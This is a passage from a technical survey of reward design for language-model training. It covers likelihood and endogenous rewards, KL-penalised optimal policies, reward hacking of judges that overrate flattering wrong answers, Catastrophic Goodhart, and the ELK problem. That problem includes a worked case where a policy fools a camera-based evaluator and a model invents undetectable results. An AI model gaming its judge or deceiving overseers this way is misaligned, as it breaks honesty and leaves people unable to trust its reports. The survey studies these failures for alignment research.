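The product is five times as large in the second case, while the mean hardly changes. Yu and colleagues use the mean. They also subtract the score that the reference answer gets with no reasoning at all, since some answers are easy to guess from the question:

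reward = mean probability with reasoning − mean probability without reasoning

If a policy gives the answer a mean probability of 0.6 without reasoning and 0.8 after reasoning, it earns the difference, 0.2. If the difference is negative, the reward is zero.

The base model Qwen2.5-7B improved from an average of 40.9 to 53.6 per cent on seven benchmarks after training on 77,000 questions outside mathematics. Training with a rule-based check reached 52.6, and training with a separate checking model reached 52.0. VeriFree reached 49.4, although Yu and colleagues ran that comparison themselves on a model Zhou and colleagues had not used. Replacing the mean with a score based on the product cut accuracy on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems, from 55.4 to 33.5 per cent.

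Yu and colleagues also asked people to label responses to 100 questions, then measured how often each method ranked a correct response above an incorrect one. The rule-based check did so 95 per cent of the time in mathematics but only 61 per cent of the time on general questions, where it missed correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. The checking model scored 92 and 69 per cent. The probability reward did better than the checking model on both, even when computed with a model of only half a billion parameters.

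Long answers are harder to reward this way because their probabilities are so small. If every token in a 200-token reference answer has a probability of 0.5, the product is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. VeriFree compares each reward with the average of the others but, unlike GRPO, does not divide by their spread, so differences between such tiny numbers produce almost no update. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that methods of this type made no progress on long answers. The logarithm of the product was the only reward that worked in every setting the study tried. In the example above, the logarithm is −139, and raising every token's probability to 0.52 increases it to −131, a large enough difference to train on. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the same logarithm to give more detailed feedback than a right-or-wrong reward can.

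Zhou and colleagues had argued against the earlier methods that used the logarithm. Besides rewarding the reasoning, those methods train the policy to write the reference answer after it, at full strength however bad the reasoning was. If the reasoning ends with "a total of 7 apples" and the correct answer is 6, the policy would learn to write "6" after an argument for 7. VeriFree multiplies this part of the update by the probability of the answer, so it has little effect when the reasoning is poor. The objection is more about how the answer is trained than about the logarithm, and a developer could change one without the other.

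The gains are also smaller on long answers that no program can check, where they would be most useful. In the 2026 comparison, the logarithmic reward did only about as well on these answers as ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers. These methods all need a reference answer too, so the judgement of what is good comes from whoever wrote it. The predictor estimates how well the reasoning leads to that answer but doesn't check whether each step is valid, so a policy can be rewarded for an unsound argument that happens to point to the right answer.

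### Finding a reward in the logits

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, make the much broader claim that every language model trained on next-token prediction already contains a general reward model, which they call the endogenous reward. They argue that a developer can extract it from the logits without reference answers or further training.

Their argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from someone's behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Let s be the text so far and a the next token. Q(s, a) is the value of writing a at this point, counting all later rewards and a bonus for keeping the choice of later tokens varied. The theory assumes that the writer is an expert who chooses tokens according to this value:

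p(a | s) = e^Q(s, a) / (sum of e^Q(s, b) over every possible token b)

A language model uses this same formula to turn its logits into probabilities. Finding the values that best explain the expert's text is therefore the same problem as training a model to predict that text, and the trained model's logits can serve as Q.

The value of the situation as a whole is V(s), the logarithm of the sum in the formula. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log p(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Writing the token leads to a longer text, s′, and the value of a token is its immediate reward plus the value of what follows, so Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′). Rearranging gives the endogenous reward:

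r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′) = log p(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

An invented three-token answer shows what happens when the rewards are added up. The value after the last token is fixed, here at zero.

| Token | Probability | log p | V before | V after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | −0.69 | 12 | 15 | −3.69 |
| Second | 0.80 | −0.22 | 15 | 11 | 3.78 |
| Third | 0.25 | −1.39 | 11 | 0 | 9.61 |
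| Whole answer | 0.10 | −2.30 | | | 9.70 |

Each V is added for one token and subtracted for the token before it, so all the V terms cancel except the first, which is 12. This value depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every answer. The total reward is the log-probability of the answer plus this constant (−2.30 + 12 = 9.70), so ranking answers to a prompt by endogenous reward is the same as ranking them by probability.

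The individual rewards contain an arbitrary part, so they are less informative than they look. Adding 5 to every logit at one position raises V there by 5 but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The next-token loss depends only on the probabilities, so training does not determine V.

#### What training on this reward produces

The outcome depends on whether the training objective includes the bonus for variety, or entropy, that the theory assumes. If it does, the policy maximises its average log-probability under the original model plus its own entropy. Apart from a constant, this sum equals the negative of the KL divergence from the original model. That negative divergence is at most zero, and it reaches zero only when the policy is identical to the original model, so a complete round of training would change nothing.

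Without the entropy term, the best policy always writes the single most probable answer. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Sampling from the model earns an average log-probability of −1.08, and always giving the first answer earns −0.92. With the entropy term, the original model scores 0, while the policy that always gives the first answer still scores −0.92 because its entropy is zero. VIPER's coin example shows the same effect. A KL penalty towards the original model gives a policy between these extremes.

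Li and colleagues' main theorem, which they prove for training without the entropy term, gives upper bounds on how far the original and trained models can fall short of the expert under the true reward. For answers of H tokens, the bound grows with H² for the original model and with H for the trained one, because small errors no longer build up as the text gets longer. The smaller bound does not prove that the trained model is better, since the original model may do much better than its own bound. Both bounds are also proportional to the original model's largest error in log-probability for any token after any text. The theorem assumes that no token earns a reward above 1, so no model can fall short by more than H in total. The trained model's bound therefore guarantees nothing if the original model misjudges even one token's probability by a factor of about three.

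The experiments were more encouraging. Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a tuned model, to choose the better of two answers on the benchmark RM-Bench. The endogenous reward was right 70.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 64.6 per cent for a verdict reward from the same model and 70.1 per cent for the best of four reward models trained on preferences. But on the benchmark's hardest pairs, the endogenous reward was right only 49.4 per cent of the time, which is about chance, compared with 57.8 per cent for the verdict reward.

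Instructions also had a strong effect on accuracy. With a prompt describing academic preferences, the endogenous reward picked the preferred answer in 76.9 per cent of academic cases. With a prompt about entertainment, it did so in only 30.4 per cent of the same cases, far worse than guessing.

In the reinforcement learning experiment, the policy and the fixed reward model both started as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8 per cent. In one of the researchers' examples, the original model starts writing Python code and invents the code's output, whereas the trained model gives a clear solution. Some of the improvement may therefore come from writing more conventional solutions, which a reward for probable text would encourage. The researchers did not compare this reward with another on this task.

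None of these experiments used the plain sum from the derivation. Li and colleagues gave later tokens less weight, because early tokens influence the rest of the text. In the mathematics training, each token counted for 5 per cent less than the one before it, so the first 45 tokens carried about 90 per cent of the total weight. With this weighting, the V terms do not cancel, and the arbitrary part of the logits affects the score. The results suggest that logits contain useful information about quality, but they do not test the theory.

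### Probable text and good text

Pan and colleagues identify two assumptions behind the endogenous reward. The first is that adding a token always has the same result, which is true when a model writes an answer alone but not when a person or program replies partway through. The second, which matters more, is that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations. Under the theory, if experts write one answer ten times as often as another, the more frequent answer must have the higher true reward. The theory therefore assumes that more probable answers are better, and the mathematics only extends that assumption to the logits.

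VIPER's videos came close to meeting this condition because the researchers chose the best episodes of trained agents. Supervised fine-tuning on carefully written answers plausibly does too. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives a similar reward for models trained this way, but subtracts a baseline from each token's log-probability. This can remove some of the credit that a token gets merely for being common.

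Web text fits the assumption poorly. People write to joke, sell, argue and mislead, and they can repeat a popular mistake more often than anyone corrects it. Text can also be probable for reasons unrelated to quality. A short answer tends to be more probable than a thorough one, because each additional token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below one, and a stock phrase tends to be more probable than an accurate but unusual one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model could reward itself for false or harmful output that fits its learned patterns, and suggest correcting it from time to time with feedback from people or rules.

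In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply the same criticism to reasoning, where a likely next step may not follow from the previous one. They sample several solutions, keep those that pass a check at the end, and reward the policy for staying close to what those solutions have in common. The check adds information about correctness that likelihood alone does not provide. They report accuracy 8.5 to 14.2 per cent higher than with standard endogenous rewards.

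Evidence that likelihood can favour the wrong option goes back to GPT-2. In *Aligning Generative Language Models with Human Values*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with the usual next-token loss on sets of questions about values and truthfulness. They then compared its loss on answers that people had preferred with its loss on those people had rejected. A lower loss means a more probable answer.

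| Situation | Preferred answer | Loss | Rejected answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles, who uses a wheelchair, asks Amy for help at the airport | Amy agrees to help | 0.023 | Amy stays at home to watch TV | 0.019 |
| Someone asks which London station to use for Hogwarts in real life | Hogwarts is fictional | 0.204 | King's Cross | 0.105 |

The model assigned a higher probability to the rejected answer in both cases. King's Cross is a likely continuation because so much writing about Hogwarts mentions it, and the words "in real life" did not outweigh that. These are selected examples from a small, old model, so they do not show how often the problem occurs. Current models would probably get both right.

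A larger experiment in the same work used Moral Stories, a dataset with equal numbers of moral and immoral actions. After next-token training on the whole dataset, a classifier judged 55.8 per cent of GPT-2's continuations to be moral, close to the proportion in the data. Training only on the moral half raised this to just 60.4 per cent, while reinforcement learning with a reward learned from the human labels produced 93.5 per cent. The last figure is inflated because the same classifier supplied the reward and graded the results. The first two figures do not have this problem, and they suggest that removing the immoral examples still left the model far from reliably producing the behaviour people wanted.

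## What behaviour scores best when the reward is predicted approval?

A verdict reward depends on how the judge assesses an answer, so it does not favour an answer merely for being common. But most training also includes a KL penalty, which depends on how probable the answer was under the initial model. The best policy therefore balances approval and initial probability, and a short calculation gives its exact form.

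### The best policy under a KL penalty

Let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to answer y, and p(y) the probability that the policy gives it. The prompt stays fixed, so the formulas leave it out. Training tries to raise this quantity:

objective = average of r(y) − β × average of ln(p(y) / p₀(y))

Both averages are over the policy's own answers. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward, although few people would want a model that could write only one thing.

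To find the best policy with the penalty, first define a target distribution:

target(y) = p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the target's probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective cancels every p₀(y) and leaves:

objective = β × ln Z − β × KL(p ‖ target)

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second is smallest, at zero, only when the policy matches the target. The best policy is therefore the target itself. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives the proof in nearly this form. The result holds for any positive β if the reward has an upper limit.

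The normalising constant Z cancels when we compare two answers. Under the best policy, the ratio of their probabilities is the starting ratio multiplied by e^(difference in reward / β). If β is 0.1 and one answer's reward is 0.5 higher, that ratio grows about 148-fold in its favour.

The formula also applies to the likelihood rewards in the previous section. If r(y) is ln p₀(y), the target is proportional to p₀(y) raised to the power 1 + 1/β, which makes common answers even more common.

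### Approval as evidence

Now let the reward be ln P(Yes | y), the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to "Yes" after reading answer y, and set β to 1. The exponential undoes the logarithm, so the best policy is:

target(y) = p₀(y) × P(Yes | y) / P(Yes)

Z equals P(Yes), the average approval of the starting model's answers. The right-hand side is Bayes' rule for the probability of y given "Yes", so training produces the starting model conditioned on the predicted assessor's approval. Korbak and colleagues derive this with a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. The result holds whether the judge is a base model or a tuned one, but only a base model's probability is close to a forecast of what a person would write.

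A developer could get the same distribution without training by sampling answers from the starting model, sampling a verdict on each from the judge's probabilities, and discarding every answer that gets a "No".

Suppose that a model can give three answers to a question. The last three columns show how often the best policy gives each one, in per cent:

| Answer | Starting probability | Predicted approval | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
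|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but odd-looking | 0.20 | 0.50 | 17 | 1 | 0.002 |
| Plausible but wrong | 0.79 | 0.60 | 81 | 34 | 0.4 |
| Flattering and wrong | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2 | 65 | 99.6 |

Readers can check the β = 1 column by counting. Of 10,000 samples from the starting model, about 2,000 are the correct answer, 7,900 the plausible one and 100 the flattering one. The judge approves 1,000, 4,740 and 99 of them, or 5,839 in total, so the correct answer makes up 17 per cent of the approved samples.

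The correct answer becomes less probable even here, because its approval of 0.50 is below the average of 0.58. The flattering answer gains little probability. At β = 1 the formula divides by P(Yes), so no answer can become more than 1/0.58, or about 1.7, times as probable as it was.

For other values of β, the best policy is proportional to p₀(y) × P(Yes | y)^(1/β). If β is 0.1, the approval probability is raised to the tenth power, which is equivalent to keeping only answers that ten independent assessors all approve. The plausible answer would pass this test 0.6 per cent of the time and the flattering one 90 per cent of the time, a large enough difference to outweigh the flattering answer's rarity under p₀. The flattering answer becomes the more likely of the two when β is below about 0.115. Ten real assessors might have disagreed about the flattery, but here the same predictor's estimate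 is used ten times, so any error in it is also raised to the tenth power.

### Weak and strong optimisation

When β is near 1, the policy writes the kind of text that the judge approves of and that the starting model already wrote fairly often. This text has the same faults as ordinary approved text, such as the plausible mistake in the example. Average approval rises only from 58 to 59 per cent.

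With a small β, average approval rises to 85 per cent and then 99 per cent, and how common an answer was at the start matters much less. The policy moves towards the answers that the judge rates highest. Some of these are excellent, but others score highly only because the judge overrates them. The more strongly the policy is optimised for high scores, the more it gains from such errors. If the judge gives one bad answer 0.99 and no good answer more than 0.95, strong enough optimisation leads the policy to give the bad one, however accurate the judge is elsewhere.

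The limit is different when the judge only accepts or rejects answers. Suppose it gives a reward of 1 to answers with predicted approval above 0.5 and 0 to the rest. As β approaches zero, the policy stops giving rejected answers but keeps the accepted ones in their original proportions. Dymetman calls this the filtered model. In the example, it would give the plausible answer 99 per cent of the time and the flattering one 1 per cent. It would never give the correct answer, but accepted answers with extreme predicted approval would get no extra reward.

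#### Why developers use a weak penalty

A KL penalty with a weight of 1 keeps the policy close to where it started, but developers train models to change them. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the penalty protects against over-optimisation but also limits how much the policy can learn. *ARMOR* (2026), which tested KL penalties on models that had begun to over-optimise, treats a weight of 1 as an extreme setting that pulls the policy back towards its weaker starting point. According to Dymetman, some developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty altogether. Anthropic's early work on training from human feedback used a weight of 0.001, which with a log-probability reward would count the same approval a thousand times.

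A value of β means little without the scale of the reward, because only r/β enters the formula. Its effect also depends on the starting model. Dymetman calculates that for a policy to pass a yes-or-no check 90 per cent of the time, β must be 0.23 if the starting model passes 10 per cent of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time. GRPO also divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, so a standard deviation of 0.1 has the same effect as making the penalty ten times weaker.

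#### Why training may miss the best policy

The formula describes the result of a perfect search. Real training can fall short of that result, which can help or hurt. GRPO learns only from answers it samples. A group of 64 samples has a 47 per cent chance of including the flattering answer, but an exploit with a starting probability of one in a million would almost never appear unless training first made similar answers more common. A run that ends early may therefore leave the judge's worst errors undiscovered.

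The policy may also be unable to represent the target. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence passes if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences pass. The policy could see only the middle token when choosing the last, so it could not learn the rule. At β = 0.2, it put 97 per cent of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97 per cent on one of them. The filtered model would have given about half its probability to the other six passing sequences. Other policies under the same restriction were much closer to the filtered model, but they passed less often, and a small β makes the pass rate count for more than anything else.

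*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, 2026) attributes part of the loss of variety to the objective itself. With a low β, the target distribution is already concentrated on a few answers, so a better training algorithm would not restore the variety. When β is 0.01, a reward difference of 0.1, which may be only noise in the judge, multiplies one answer's probability relative to another's by about 22,000.

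### Probabilities and logits

The size of the flattering answer's advantage also depends on which function of the judge's output becomes the reward. The table gives that answer's share under the best policy, in per cent:

| Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 1.5 | 36 | 97 |
| Logarithm of that probability | 1.7 | 65 | 99.6 |
| Logit of "Yes" minus logit of "No" | 42 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 |

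Unlike the probability and its logarithm, the logit difference has no upper limit. It equals the logarithm of the odds, which are 99 to 1 for the flattering answer and 1.5 to 1 for the plausible one. Using it as the reward at β = 1 multiplies each answer's starting probability by its odds.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal et al., 2024) compares two good answers with approval of 0.99 and 0.999. At β = 1, a logit reward multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about ten, while a log-probability reward multiplies it by only 1.01. People would hardly notice the difference between the two answers, and a learned reward is unlikely to measure it reliably.

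They apply this to reward models fitted to human comparisons, whose scores are on the logit scale. First they subtract the score of a reference answer, which gives the Bradley–Terry scores a zero point. Then they take the logarithm of the sigmoid:

reward = ln σ(r(y) − r(reference))

The reward is the log-probability that an assessor would prefer the answer to the reference. For helpfulness, the reference score was roughly the 85th percentile of scores for the starting model's answers, so the reward rises steeply for poor answers and levels off for good ones. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal.

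The same change affects how criteria combine. Suppose one answer has a 0.9 chance of counting as helpful and a 0.9 chance of counting as harmless, while another has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. Their logits add up to the same total, so a rubric that adds raw scores can let a very high score on one criterion make up for a failure on another. Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the chances, which favours the first answer by a factor of 1.8. If the two judgements are independent, the product is the chance of meeting both criteria.

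Wang and colleagues trained a small tuned version of Google's PaLM 2 with each kind of reward. Two larger models not used in the training compared the results. When the goal was to be both helpful and harmless, the transformed reward did better at every KL distance, and the untransformed one got worse at large distances. The reward models were small networks fitted to human choices, so the experiment tests the shape of the reward, not the accuracy of a predictor's judgments.

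### Why a small KL distance is no guarantee

A developer might accept a small β and monitor the KL divergence, stopping training if the policy moves too far. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this can fail completely when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme reward shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

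Their construction leaves the policy's behaviour almost unchanged and makes extreme rewards slightly more frequent. For example, suppose that the starting model gets a reward above t with probability 1/t³, and that a new policy does so with probability 10/t:

| Extreme reward, t | Frequency at the start | Frequency in the new policy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
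| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in a million | 0.00003 |

In each row, the extreme rewards add at least 10 to the average, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero down the table. If those rewards come from errors in the reward, the policy in the last row scores far better than the starting model but is no more useful. With an exponential tail, where the starting frequency is e^(−t), the same gain requires a divergence of about 10 however large t is.

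Kwa and colleagues, however, measured two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts, and most of the results suggested light tails. The models had 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and both were fitted to judge chat answers. The researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would have produced a divergence of about 13, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. They could not search every sequence, and they warn that future rewards may have heavier tails.

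A reward with an upper limit rules out this particular failure, which is a reason to use the probability of "Yes" or its logarithm. The limit has to apply to each answer. If a developer applies a sigmoid to the average reward instead, a few enormous errors can still bring the average close to the limit, and the policy then scores best by changing little else. Limits have a drawback when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would ignore very large losses if its reward were clipped.

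Bounded rewards remain open to ordinary exploitation. Moving all the probability onto an answer that the starting model gave 1 per cent of the time produces a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6. For behaviour that appeared once in a million samples, the divergence is 13.8, which is only 0.014 per token in a 1,000-token answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), on errors in automatic checks, observes that the divergence penalty limits how much a policy changes but not the direction of the change. The penalty keeps exploitation rare only if the starting model rarely exploited the check and the divergence is also small. *ARMOR* adds that the usual penalty penalises the policy for writing text that was unlikely under the starting model, but penalises it very little for abandoning other good answers. The policy can therefore adopt a shortcut everywhere with little penalty if the starting model already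 used it fairly often.

Kwa and colleagues prove that optimisation keeps improving true quality if quality has no upper limit and the reward's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. A judge's errors are unlikely to be independent, so light tails alone don't guarantee this improvement. Suppose a judge scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large errors in both directions on mediocre ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but nearly all the highest scores go to mediocre answers. The researchers suspect that this kind of dependence explains why true quality fell under continued optimisation in earlier experiments, even though reward models seem to have light tails. Experiments covered later measured how policies find such errors in language-model judges.

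### Is the trained model still a predictor?

The Bayesian reading of feedback training is hopeful. If the result is the starting model conditioned on approval, it may still be a predictor, but of a narrower range of text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how far this could support the safe use of powerful models. It treats a pretrained language model as predicting what a camera would record, where the camera is the whole process by which text reaches the training data. A prompt conditions the prediction on the camera having recorded certain words. Given the start of a research project, for example, the model could predict the report written a year later.

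A developer can condition a predictor only on what is observed, such as what a camera records. In an example from earlier work, a camera watches a diamond in a vault. The developer can condition on the camera showing the diamond, but a thief might have put a picture of it in front of the lens. In training on a verdict, "Yes" corresponds to the camera image. Conditioning on "Yes" selects answers that would get approval. Whether those answers are also true depends on how the predictor relates approval to truth, which the next section discusses.

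Hubinger and colleagues use the term "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" for the claim that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) produces a predictor conditioned in this way, rather than an agent with goals of its own. If it is true, developers can make the model safer by choosing a better condition. An agent that pursues reward would keep doing so under any condition, perhaps while hiding it.

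They consider the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain", and describe two ways it could fail. First, a good predictor of human text needs some machinery for planning, because people plan. Training on helpfulness might at first produce a prediction of a very helpful person, then remove everything except that person's planning and use it to choose the model's own actions. Second, the condition may be complicated. A prompt can supply a condition without changing the model's parameters, but training has to store it in them. An agent with a simple goal, which works out what will earn reward as it acts, might need less storage. They think the hypothesis is more likely to hold if the starting point has a lasting influence on training, and that a KL penalty or some continued pretraining would help.

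Korbak and colleagues' result cannot show whether the trained model is a predictor or an agent, because it concerns the probabilities of answers and not the computation that produces them. A predictor and an agent could give the same answers to every training prompt and behave differently on other prompts. Korbak and colleagues also call their account preliminary, since it does not yet explain some regularities in how reward grows during training.

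Later experiments suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning is a poor way to condition a model exactly, as the literal version of the hypothesis requires. Most of these experiments used automatic checks of correctness instead of judges. Conditioning on a correct answer would leave the relative frequencies of different correct answers unchanged, but trained reasoning models lose variety. They do better than their base models on a single attempt, but *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reports that base models often catch up when both get many attempts. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) trained a model more directly to match the base model's distribution with incorrect answers removed. It solved a wider range of theorem-proving problems than models trained by other methods.

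The weaker claim that training mostly reweights what the starting model could already do has more support. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) cites work in which sampling from a sharpened base model matched or beat reinforcement learning. But *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that whether this holds depends on how often the training samples succeed. When small models had to learn to switch tools after a failure, training with too few successes only strengthened their old behaviour, but above a certain threshold they found the new action and applied it to other rules.

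Anthropic's *persona selection model* (2026) is a recent account related to the hypothesis. In this account, a tuned assistant is still a character that the underlying predictor simulates, and training changes which character this is. The assistant can also have skills that no character in the pretraining text could have had, such as using a company's format for calling software tools. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* points out that how much of a model's behaviour comes from the character is still an open question. The account therefore does not rule out goals that belong to the underlying network.

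## Does the predictor report what is true or what people would say?

Training on a verdict reward makes approved answers more frequent. It favors true answers only if the judge's "Yes" depends on what happened, not just on what a person would believe happened. The two usually match because people are mostly right about things they can check, but they differ when people are mistaken, deceived or divided.

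### Two ways to fit the same answers

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, described the problem in 2021. Suppose a developer trains a model to do a task, such as trading shares, and to answer questions about the world. The developer picks training questions that people can answer reliably, and hopes the model will then answer other questions by reporting what it has inferred. If it bought shares because it predicted a merger, it should mention the merger when someone asks.

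Two different models would do well on this data. Both work out what is happening, but the first describes it, while the second outputs its prediction of what a person would say about it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), call the first a direct translator and the second a human simulator. If the people who supplied the answers were always right, both models have the same loss, so the data cannot favour either.

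If those people made predictable mistakes, the human simulator fits their answers better. Suppose they answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions and got 20 wrong. A direct translator that allows for occasional mistakes assigns probability 0.98 to the correct answer every time, so its average loss is −(0.98 × ln 0.98 + 0.02 × ln 0.02), or about 0.098. A human simulator that can predict which 20 they got wrong has a loss close to zero. Collecting more answers of the same quality makes training favor reproducing the mistakes even more strongly.

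Christiano also argued that the human simulator may be easier to learn than the direct translator. A model that already predicts people can reuse that ability to answer questions. A direct translator needs rules for converting the model's description of the world into human terms, which may divide up the world differently. In an example from ELK, a person thinks of a diamond as "inside the vault" or "out of the country", while the model records what occupies each point in space. That conversion is simple, but one covering all of language might not be.

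Many machine-learning researchers expect the predictor to report what is true. They reason that a model has to understand a situation to predict it, and that reporting this understanding seems simpler than simulating a person's reaction to the situation. Christiano and colleagues also find this plausible, but they worry that nothing in the training data guarantees it.

A base model used as a judge more clearly reports what people would say, because pretraining teaches it to predict text that people wrote, mistakes included. A truthful "Yes" is a by-product of people's tendency to write true things. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes a related point about all token probabilities. After a coin toss, a text might continue with "Heads" or "The coin landed on Heads", so the probability of one event is split between two wordings. Even if every outcome had a single wording, the probabilities would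 match what writers believe only if writers reported their beliefs faithfully.

### The diamond as a reward problem

The earlier example of a thief who puts a picture of a diamond in front of a camera comes from ELK, where an AI system operates the vault. The system considers many sequences of actions, and a predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each one. A second model, trained on human evaluations, scores the forecast video, and the system carries out the sequence with the best score. People cannot follow the more complicated sequences, so they rely on the video to evaluate them.

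Suppose one plan stops the thief and another lets the thief escape and leave the picture, so both end with the same image of a diamond on its pedestal.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stopped the thief | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief took the diamond and left a picture | Diamond | Yes | No |

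The human simulator gives both outcomes the same reward, so the deception can earn more on average if it is more reliable. Suppose the reward is 1 whenever the camera shows a diamond, guarding the diamond leaves it visible in 90 per cent of attempts, and the picture works in 99 per cent. The average rewards are then 0.90 and 0.99. If the starting policy tries the picture 1 per cent of the time and β is 0.01, the formula for the best policy multiplies the picture's odds by e^9, or about 8,100, and the trained policy would use the picture 99 per cent of the time. With a reward from the direct translator, the picture would earn nothing, and the trained policy would almost never use it.

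The same problem can arise in text. If a language model writes up an experiment and invents a result that no reader could detect as false, a judge that predicts readers' verdicts will score it as highly as an honest result.

The missing information is probably already inside the system. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the picture placed in front of the lens. Extra cameras would help only until the system found a plan that fooled all of them. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a model that reports what the predictor has inferred, so that people can reject plans that merely look good.

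In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind ELK, offered prizes for ways to do this. It awarded prizes to 32 of the 197 proposals it received, but *ELK prize results* lists a counterexample to each main family of proposals. One family penalises sudden changes in the answers. In one example, a screen showing a false image goes up faster in each of a series of thefts. A direct translator always answers that the diamond has gone. A human simulator gives the same answer until the screen goes up between two camera frames, then answers that the diamond is still there. Penalising this switch would favour the direct translator if the developer could tell when two situations were nearly the same. But a predictor might store its description of the world in something like sentences, where inserting "not" changes the facts greatly while barely changing the description.

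Another proposal rewards answers that vary with the predictor's internal state even when the video stays the same. A human simulator could earn this reward by choosing at random among the stories that fit the video. Nobody observed a trained model doing this. The Alignment Research Center looks for methods that work in the worst case, and a method that fails in an imagined case could still work on the models developers train.

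### Could training find the concept of human values?

Wentworth considered a more hopeful possibility in *Alignment By Default* (2020), giving about a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of predictors would represent human values simply. Networks trained to predict often represent a concept such as "tree" simply, perhaps as one direction in their activations. He attributes this to trees being a natural abstraction, meaning a summary of the information about something that matters far away from it. Distant events can depend on whether something is a tree, but not on the position of each of its molecules. He thought that human values might also be a natural abstraction.

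Further training would still have to use that representation. Any data about what people want comes from some process, such as raters choosing between answers in a hurry, and a capable learner with enough data can model that process. Wentworth hoped the data would be too noisy for that. The concept of human values would then fit the data about as well as anything else, and would have the advantage of already being available. This would require data accurate enough to identify human values but too noisy for the learner to work out how people collected it.

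A made-up example shows how narrow this window could be. Suppose "good" matches 95 per cent of the labels and "what raters call good" matches 99 per cent. If the learner assumes error rates of 5 and 1 per cent, the average losses are 0.199 and 0.056 nats per label. Each label then adds an average of about 0.14 to the log-odds in favour of "what raters call good". Even if the learner initially favours "good" by 1,000 to 1, about 50 labels cancel that advantage, and 100 labels put "what raters call good" ahead by more than 1,000 to 1.

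Wentworth acknowledged that the window might not exist. He put the chance of success at 10 to 20 per cent if predictors do represent values simply, and at about 10 per cent overall. A reader objected in the comments that a predictor good enough to have a concept of human values would also have concepts of what people say about values, probably one for each of several groups. If the training signal consists of what people say, one of these concepts would fit it better than the concept of values. Wentworth agreed that this was why his estimate was low, and said he expected the approach to fail for this reason even if values are a natural abstraction. The reader also suggested removing the concepts of what people say for the duration of training, but was not very confident that it would work.

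A base model has already been trained on trillions of tokens of what people say, so it is far past Wentworth's window. The objection also applies to the proposal, examined in a later section, to use a language model as a full account of human values.

### Replies

The difference between a human simulator and a direct translator probably matters little if the judge only rates ordinary answers. The two agree wherever people can check, and developers mostly need judgements on things that competent people can assess, such as whether a summary contains an invented date. However, reinforcement learning gradually replaces ordinary answers with high-scoring ones, so cases where the verdict differs from the truth can be rare at the start of training and common by the end. In the previous section's example, a flattering and wrong answer went from 1 per cent of the policy's output to 65 per cent because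 the judge overrated it.

A base model's prediction reflects what most writers say, including claims that an expert may be able to refute. A developer can respond by changing the prompt to ask for the verdict of an expert, or of someone who has thought about the question for a long time. This should help with popular mistakes that experts have written about, because naming an expert changes which text is likely to follow. It helps less in the diamond example, because a careful expert who sees only the video can be deceived by a sufficiently good picture, and an accurate prediction of that expert's verdict would include the error.

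The prompt could instead describe a document written with hindsight, such as the report of an inquiry that opened the vault a year later. Texts often state an outcome before the events that led to it, so a predictor can in principle produce better work than the people who wrote its training text. A predictor of chess games might play unusually strong moves for White if the text first stated that White won. Hindsight makes the observer better informed, but the judge still predicts what that observer would write.

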